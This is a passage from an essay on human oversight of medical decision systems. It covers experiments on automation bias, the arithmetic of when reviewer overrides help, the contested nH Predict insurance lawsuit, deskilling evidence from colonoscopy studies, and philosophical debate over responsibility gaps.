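The doctor with 206 disagreements reasons correctly from what she knows. In experiments, doctors have also shown automation bias, which means following a system when the evidence in front of them should have made them stop.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They thought the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

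| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists could see the image, so they weren't dependent in Hardwig's sense. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product that a hospital would buy, and radiologists might have grown suspicious over weeks of real use. But users of a system that errs less often get less practice at catching errors.

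Language models test a person's control over a decision somewhat differently, because they supply an argument as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

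Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors in the unaltered group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include three cases the researchers didn't alter. If scores on those didn't change, wrong advice lowered scores by roughly 28 points in the cases where doctors received it.

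The trial had no group without the model, so part of that gap may be the loss of good advice rather than damage from bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared correct and incorrect advice with no advice. Correct advice made a right decision much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without help. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a particular problem for clinics with no specialist, which have the most to gain from an expert system but the fewest people who can catch its mistakes.

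According to the review, showing users an explanation doesn't reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. MYCIN's printed rules would probably have worked better than most explanations, because a doctor could dispute a particular rule. A fluent paragraph from a language model can make a wrong diagnosis sound well supported without giving the reader anything to check it against.

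Not every study finds that doctors copy the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in which a chatbot, *PreA*, gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, they did little better than chance. They also found no detectable difference between the groups in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying on a busy ward. But a doctor who agrees with good advice will write much the same note as one who ignores it, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial couldn't show what would happen when the chatbot was wrong.

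### When overriding makes things worse

It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers should simply disagree more. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A reviewer looks at them all, corrects 20 of the 50 errors, and overturns 40 of the correct decisions. The number of correct decisions is now

950 + 20 − 40 = 930,

so accuracy has fallen from 95% to 93%. The reviewer may well feel useful, because she can point to 20 people whom she saved from a mistake. The 40 people she harmed are harder to find, especially if nobody checks her changes afterwards.

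Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right, and only 20 of her 60 were. Since she caught 20 errors, she needed to overturn fewer than 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2%, to improve accuracy. This limit gets stricter as the system gets better. If the system got 990 decisions right and she still caught 40% of its 10 errors, she would correct only four, so she could wrongly overturn no more than three of the 990 and still improve accuracy.

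She also let 30 errors through. Telling her to trust the system less might reduce that number, but she would probably overturn more correct decisions. Telling her to trust it more would do the opposite. To reduce both kinds of mistake, she has to get better at recognizing which decisions are wrong.

She could also review fewer cases. Suppose the system can mark 100 of its decisions as doubtful, and those include 30 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer sees only these and performs as before, she will correct 12 errors and overturn about three correct decisions. Accuracy rises to 95.9% with a tenth of the work. The gain depends on how reliably the system marks its doubtful decisions, and she will not see the 20 errors it leaves unmarked.

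A reviewer who lowers the accuracy of decisions can still reduce the harm they do. If she corrects 20 errors and introduces 40, but each error she corrects would have done three times as much harm as each one she introduces, her review prevents 60 units of harm and causes 40. An institution might reasonably keep such a reviewer.

Evidence on overrides points in both directions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians make too many exceptions to formulas, and a study of hiring found something similar. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, but those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Managers may care about more than how long people stay, but the test seems to have predicted that better than they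 did.

Medicine offers less direct evidence. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial shows that putting a person in charge of a system that is better at the task can waste most of the system's advantage. It doesn't show that the doctors read the model's correct answers and rejected them, because some may have asked it weaker questions than the researchers did, or not asked at all.

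The best evidence for human overrides comes from a study of child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the computer show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt the score.

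### nH Predict and pressure from an employer

The reviewers in these experiments were free to disagree. An employer can take away that freedom without changing anyone's formal powers, and a current American lawsuit alleges that one employer did this.

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, used it for older people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the American public insurance for over-65s. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

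The complaint alleges that the company relied on the program to cut off care that patients' own doctors thought necessary. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family paid for his care until he died.

The complaint also alleges that managers told the staff handling these cases to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's prediction, that they later narrowed the target to 1%, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could make exceptions, but they would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones. Either way, an employee who thought the program was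 wrong about a patient would have had a personal reason not to say so.

UnitedHealth has denied that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions, describing it as a guide that helps staff, families and carers plan what care a patient may need. The allegations remain unproven. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. The contract claims concern the company's plan documents, which told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth had also had to hand over internal information by September 2026.

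Potter was responding to social media posts about an AI with a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the complaint's allegation that patients who appealed against denials won more than 90% of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the success rate how many of the other denials were wrong. But if the figures are accurate, appeals could do very little to correct the program's mistakes.

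If the allegations are true, nH Predict is a clearer case of lost control than van den Hoven's niche. The staff could have known that a patient needed another week. The obstacle would have been their manager, so making the program easier to understand wouldn't have helped.

### What makes control real

A reviewer needs enough time to form a view. If checking a prescription renewal properly takes five minutes, a doctor can check 96 in an eight-hour day. A manager who assigns her 400 has in effect decided that about three-quarters will go through unchecked, whatever the hospital's policy. ProPublica reported in 2023 that in two months, doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had turned down more than 300,000 payment requests that a program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a routine check of claims for common, low-cost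 tests. Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though, so the doctors' approval in those cases can't have been a judgement about the individual patient.

Time to review a decision is of little use without independent evidence that could show the system is wrong. The air traffic controller can look out of a window, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an artificial substitute for such evidence. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training received six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average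 rating it received from three language models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the lights. The lights are also limited because three more models reading the same case can catch a mistake in reasoning but can't supply a fact missing from the record. If nobody has written down an amputation, all four models will miss it, and somebody has to see or talk to the patient to find out.

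Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the system's answer probably matters too. A radiologist who writes down her own rating first can compare the system's rating with it. Newer tools often reverse that order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and reports a sign of overreliance. Asking for the doctor's view first takes longer, so a hospital might do it only for decisions that are hard to undo.

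A reviewer must also be able to disagree with the system without being punished. Someone should still check her overrides, since the reviewer who turned 95% into 93% needs to find out that she did, but her employer should judge them by whether they turned out to be right. A target for how often or how far staff may depart from the system, like the one in the nH Predict complaint, penalises good and bad overrides alike. Rooksby suggests training, extra time for supervisory duties, and channels such as an internal ombudsman or anonymous complaints, so that staff who notice something odd about a system can report it after the rush is over. She prefers this to making each user answer for the system's soundness, as van den Hoven's idea of "meta-task responsibility" would.

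The most developed general account of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. The person may have too little information or too few options, as when her job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or she may misunderstand what the system can do. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to people acting through machines and set two conditions for control.

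The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. A dosing program should recommend a lower dose when a patient's kidneys begin to fail. It should also respond if her doctors have good reason to worry more about bleeding than about clots. Arkansas's home care program failed this test because it didn't properly account for cerebral palsy, which everyone involved would have agreed affects how much help a person needs.

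The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. According to *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026), that person must understand the system's real capabilities and be aware of being morally responsible for its behaviour. Arkansas did badly on this condition too. Its officials hadn't projected the size of the cuts, so it is doubtful that any of them understood what the program would do.

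Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, as did the result of Raz's test for the insurer's money-saving program. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine a system must also respond to the reasons of patients and clinicians, and that differences in power often prevent this. Their main example is a system that supports decisions about pain treatment. If it gives no weight to what patients report about their pain, or to a doctor who believes them, neither patient nor doctor has meaningful control over it, even if the doctor signs the prescription.

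Neither condition clearly requires a person to approve each decision. Some people who write about weapons say an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning under existing military procedures can be enough. For medical decisions, the answer probably depends on what approval would add. A hospital could let a dosing program act alone on routine cases, give a named specialist the time and data to follow its results, and let her change its limits or switch it off. She would have more control over the program than a doctor who signs 400 of its decisions a day.

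## Does reliance on the system erode the skill needed to check it?

A specialist who supervises a dosing program can correct it only as long as she can tell a good dose from a bad one. She learned to do that by setting doses herself, which the program now does for her. If her skill fades with disuse, she may miss the program's mistakes even if the hospital gives her time, data and the freedom to disagree.

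### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analyzed this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't figure out how to automate. Usually, the operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

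Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An operator who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. He also starts without a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

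Monitoring the system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge those decisions.

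Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and might be "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills.

Later research suggests that automation weakens pilots' thinking skills more than their manual ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A doctor needs the same skills to check a program's advice.

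### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI program that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures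 at each centre after the change, while the doctors got used to the program. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the program arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. This fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the fall was mostly in less dangerous growths.

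The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the program, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance.

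The detection rate on days with AI is another reason for caution. At 25.3%, it was lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance. Haste or a different mix of patients might also have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI, or the doctors might have begun to look less carefully even with the program running.

If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It seems unlikely that someone with 28 years' experience would forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a detection program was on. Replying to letters, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

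### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Other studies have looked for deskilling and not found it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

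| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got detectably worse. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the program, and after statistical adjustment their later unaided rate was no different from their initial unaided rate. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the uncertainty range.

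Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the program. But switching can't be the whole explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers 4,712 matched patients at one centre where half the rooms had a detection program and doctors switched back and forth for three years. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group suggests that these doctors may have carried over skills they had learned from the program. Three years of ordinary practice could also have improved their work, or hidden a loss of skill.

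The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill to AI is weaker than the publicity for the Polish study suggests. It is also almost entirely about spotting growths on a screen, so we can infer little from it about harder judgements such as whether to operate.

### Trainees who never learn

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay of a skill the learner once had. An employer can detect this loss by comparing people's scores with their earlier ones, and can try to reverse it by restoring the practice they lost. A trainee who has relied on a system from the start has no earlier score to compare with and no old skill to revive.

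Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers. All did a basic coding task using a software library they didn't know, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). Those who had used AI did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial tested what people learned from one short task, so the gap might shrink or grow over a career.

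Trainees may also misjudge how much they need to check. *Brainrot* (2026) describes research on office workers who used AI while learning new skills. They were worse at answering technical questions and at identifying the AI's limitations, but more confident in what it could do.

Other trainees have learned well with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with a detection program later did better on quality measures when working independently, though the study included only six doctors. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combined 12 randomised trials of simulated clinical training. AI-assisted teaching produced better skills in surgery and other invasive procedures, but made no clear difference to assessment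 and diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with a diagnostic program scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

These results are consistent if the effect on skill depends on how much of the thinking the trainee still does. A detection program draws a box on the screen, but the trainee still has to look at the growth and decide what it is, and can learn from doing so. A coding assistant can supply finished code, so the engineer may never learn why it works. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also supports this explanation. People asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers may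 have been more likely to ask, however, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

### The feedback problem

An expert system gets much of its knowledge, and most of its corrections, from human experts. If good systems lead fewer people to train as specialists, or lead specialists to practise less, fewer people will be able to tell when a system is wrong or out of date.

This decline can be hard to see, because weaker experts make a system look better. Suppose a program makes mistakes in 5% of its decisions, and a hospital asks specialists to audit 1,000 of them each year. The sample contains about 50 mistakes. Specialists who recognise 80% of mistakes will find 40 and report an error rate of 4%. If their successors recognise only 40%, they will find 20 and report 2%. The hospital will conclude that the program's error rate has halved, although it hasn't changed.

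Clinical trials may have a similar flaw. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it during the same three months. A trial run in those months would have shown a gain of nearly 3 points from AI, even though the doctors had found more adenomas before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a decline in unaided detection could account for part of the benefit in published trials, where AI raised detection by about 8 points on average. This assumes that AI caused the decline in the Polish data, but the possibility is a good reason to record how well people perform before a system is introduced.

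A learned system can also pass its mistakes on to its next version. If doctors accept a wrong diagnosis and write it in the patient's notes, and developers train the next version on those notes, it will learn the mistake as if a doctor had confirmed it. Checking a system takes confidence as well as skill. In interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), cancer clinicians said they had become less sharp at planning radiation treatment by hand and checking its quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree."

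The problem is less serious when outcomes show whether a decision was right. Samuel's checkers program could learn from its wins and losses without an expert to judge them. A laboratory can confirm that a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but it never receives the growths that both doctor and program missed. No test shows whether a frail patient was right to refuse a drug. Decisions like these will still require people who can judge well without the system.

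### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that writing, arithmetic aids and computers led people to reorganise and specialise their thinking more than they damaged it. They see the danger in delegating without structure, particularly when AI takes over evaluating evidence and people develop no new practices for exercising their own judgement. Davy van de Sande, Stefan Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, similarly argue that endoscopists who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into inspecting hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

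Losing a skill to a system is harmless only if the system is reliable, there is a fallback when it fails, and the judgements people still make don't depend on that skill. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions. It almost never makes a mistake, another one is easy to find, and a shopkeeper who can't do long division can still see that a bill of £4,000 for bread is wrong.

Reliability can make up for a large loss of skill. Suppose a program raises detection from 28% to 30% while it is running, but unaided detection falls to 22%. If doctors have to work without it in a fraction u of procedures, the average rate is

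30(1 − u) + 22u = 30 − 8u.

This stays above the original 28% as long as the program is unavailable for fewer than a quarter of procedures. A hospital where the program fails three days a year would be much better off using it.

The fallback matters more when work can't wait. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the program is running again, but nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. A fallback can also disappear without anyone noticing. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks that their employer presumably thought they could still do.

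Expert systems most often fail the third condition. An endoscopist who no longer searches the bowel herself can't easily notice what the program has overlooked. In a letter printed beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry especially about serrated growths, which detection programs are worse at finding. A doctor who waits for the program to mark growths will tend to miss the same ones it does.

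### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

One remedy is to reserve some work for people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that a system that assigns tasks should sometimes give people work it would otherwise give to an AI, accepting "minor inefficiencies" to keep them in practice. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift.

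In medicine, these inefficiencies may harm patients. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't. At those rates, an endoscopist who does 500 procedures a year and turns AI off for one in ten would miss an adenoma in about one extra patient a year. The harm is probably small, because most of the extra growths found with AI were tiny and AI didn't increase the number of advanced growths found. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies in which skilled endoscopists also benefited from AI. If that result is right, a hospital couldn't avoid the harm by giving the AI-free sessions to its best doctors.

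Such sessions may also not work. The Polish endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 later procedures without AI, which is far more unaided practice than a hospital would normally schedule. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that practice didn't prevent it. Doctors may need feedback as well as practice, and van de Sande and colleagues sensibly recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately.

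Practice on simulators or old cases puts no patient at risk. A radiology department could have its staff read scans from past patients whose diagnoses are now certain, including some that the program got wrong. It would have to pay for their time, and the cases could contain only known kinds of failure. Bainbridge therefore thought that simulator training should teach general strategies for solving problems rather than fixed responses to particular faults. She warned against planting extra errors in the live system to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting it.

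For trainees, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each person tasks just beyond their current ability, with AI help that tapers off as they improve. Most juniors learn by handling routine cases, which are also the cheapest work to automate, so this means paying people to do slowly what a machine could do at once. A hospital that pays for this training may then lose its new specialists to one that didn't, so each hospital has a reason to leave the training to others. Professional bodies could reduce that incentive by requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before anyone qualifies.

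Changing how the assistant works may have fewer drawbacks than keeping it switched off. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* recommends asking users for a first attempt, delaying help or giving only partial hints. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed over less of the work to a language model when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. It also notes that assistants that guide users with questions have prevented skill losses in earlier studies, but haven't yet left people better off than working without AI. Doctors who are short of time may still choose an assistant that just gives the answer.

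Keeping operators skilled costs more as systems improve, because operators get less practice at handling faults. An operator whose plant fails once in five years gets almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A hospital will find that spending hardest to justify when its program hasn't made a noticeable mistake for years.

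## Who answers when a system decides wrongly?

Even a program with years of good results will eventually harm someone. Suppose a hospital's dosing program recommends too high a dose of a blood thinner, a nurse gives it, and the patient bleeds badly. When the family asks who is responsible, they could mean several things.

They may be asking who caused the bleed. The nurse, the engineer who wrote the dosing formula and the manager who bought the program all played a part, so all have causal responsibility. Moral responsibility is narrower and belongs only to people who can fittingly be blamed or praised. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths either way, but she is to blame if she dropped the tube on purpose and not if she stumbled because a fly got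 in her eye.

Professional responsibility comes with a job. The nurse has a duty to check the patient's chart, and her regulator can discipline her for skipping it even if the patient comes to no harm. Legal responsibility is what a court will enforce, often by making somebody pay, and a person or organization can have it without being at fault. In many countries, a hospital has to pay for harm caused by its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong.

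The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out three conditions for blame that most philosophers roughly accept. The person must have contributed to the outcome and had some control over it, been able to know what her action might lead to, and been free to act differently. Ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have avoided it. The nurse has a good excuse if her screen showed only a dose, but not if it also showed that the patient's kidneys were failing and her training covered what that means for this drug.

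### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions. He started with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. An operator who runs such a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

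Matthias thought that machines that learn break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
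3. Its operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or is doing a job for which no expert is available.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of the harm it does, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that harm.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.
6. So there will be more and more harm for which nobody can justly answer.

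One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. Its builders made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient told he has cancer may suffer a great deal. But the programmer had good reason to prefer false alarms to missed cancers, and requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose. Another example is a Mars rover that learns from video which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. Its decision depended on what it had learned on Mars as well as on what its programmer wrote.

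This argument largely doesn't apply to rule-based systems. Matthias accepted that their programmers lose some control over the order in which the rules apply, but he pointed out that people can still inspect the stored rules and correct them. Today's language models are an intermediate case. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so a hospital can test the version it will use, which it couldn't do with a system that retrained itself on every patient. The hospital can estimate how often the model will be wrong, but it can't predict the model's output for the next patient.

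Matthias didn't think such estimates helped. In a footnote, he argued that statistics on how well most elevators perform can't guarantee against error, and so don't settle who is responsible when an error occurs. This is probably the weakest point in his argument. A hospital that knows its program's error rate can't tell which patients the mistakes will affect, but it has chosen to run that risk.

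### Critics who find someone responsible

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses this kind of foresight to reject Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires control. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he chose to drive knowing he might have one. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, though not when or where. The paper concludes that people can be responsible for harm they could no longer prevent if they freely took the risk and could have foreseen that kind of harm. It accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

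The comparison works well for a hospital board that has read the test results, but less well for a nurse who had no say in buying the program. Someone can also be answerable for a risk without deserving blame for it. A driver whose seizures had stopped years ago, and whose doctor had cleared him to drive, would owe the cyclist an explanation and perhaps compensation, but few people would think he had done wrong. A hospital that tested its program carefully and monitored its results could be in the same position.

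Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that a responsibility gap, where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame, would be a contradiction. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can't be a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people see responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. Sometimes the harm was an accident and no one is to blame. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could no longer steer properly but could have left the car at home. Similarly, if a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, they are to blame even though none of them was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also warn against judging a machine's action by how much we would blame a human for it. A machine that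 can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and we don't assume someone must be to blame whenever a child breaks something.

The argument from contradiction shows less than it seems to, because it depends on defining a gap as blame that is fitting but impossible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) instead defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people can attribute and the responsibility they would expect, which is not contradictory. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do think a real problem remains, which they call a control gap. A system has a control gap when its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, exposing others to unacceptable risk. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap before anyone gets hurt.

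In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the usual definitions of a responsibility gap are defective and proposes replacing the concept with two others. These are epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where the wrong parties have control or have too little of it. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A log of which version of the dosing program ran and what the nurse saw would help investigators find out who was to blame for the bleed, but it wouldn't help the specialist who had noticed the fault a month earlier and had no authority to switch the program off.

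Other critics agree that people remain responsible but differ on which people. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. This reverses Matthias's fourth step, and the problem becomes how to deal with so many responsible people. To choose among them, Gong (2025) would assign responsibility primarily to those who voluntarily made the choice that put the situation out of control and who expected to benefit personally from it. A vendor that removed a safety check to sell a faster product would meet both conditions. It is less clear who would meet them if a charity gave away a diagnostic program and expected nothing in return, although Gong holds that in theory someone meets both in every apparent responsibility gap.

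### Can a gap be acceptable?

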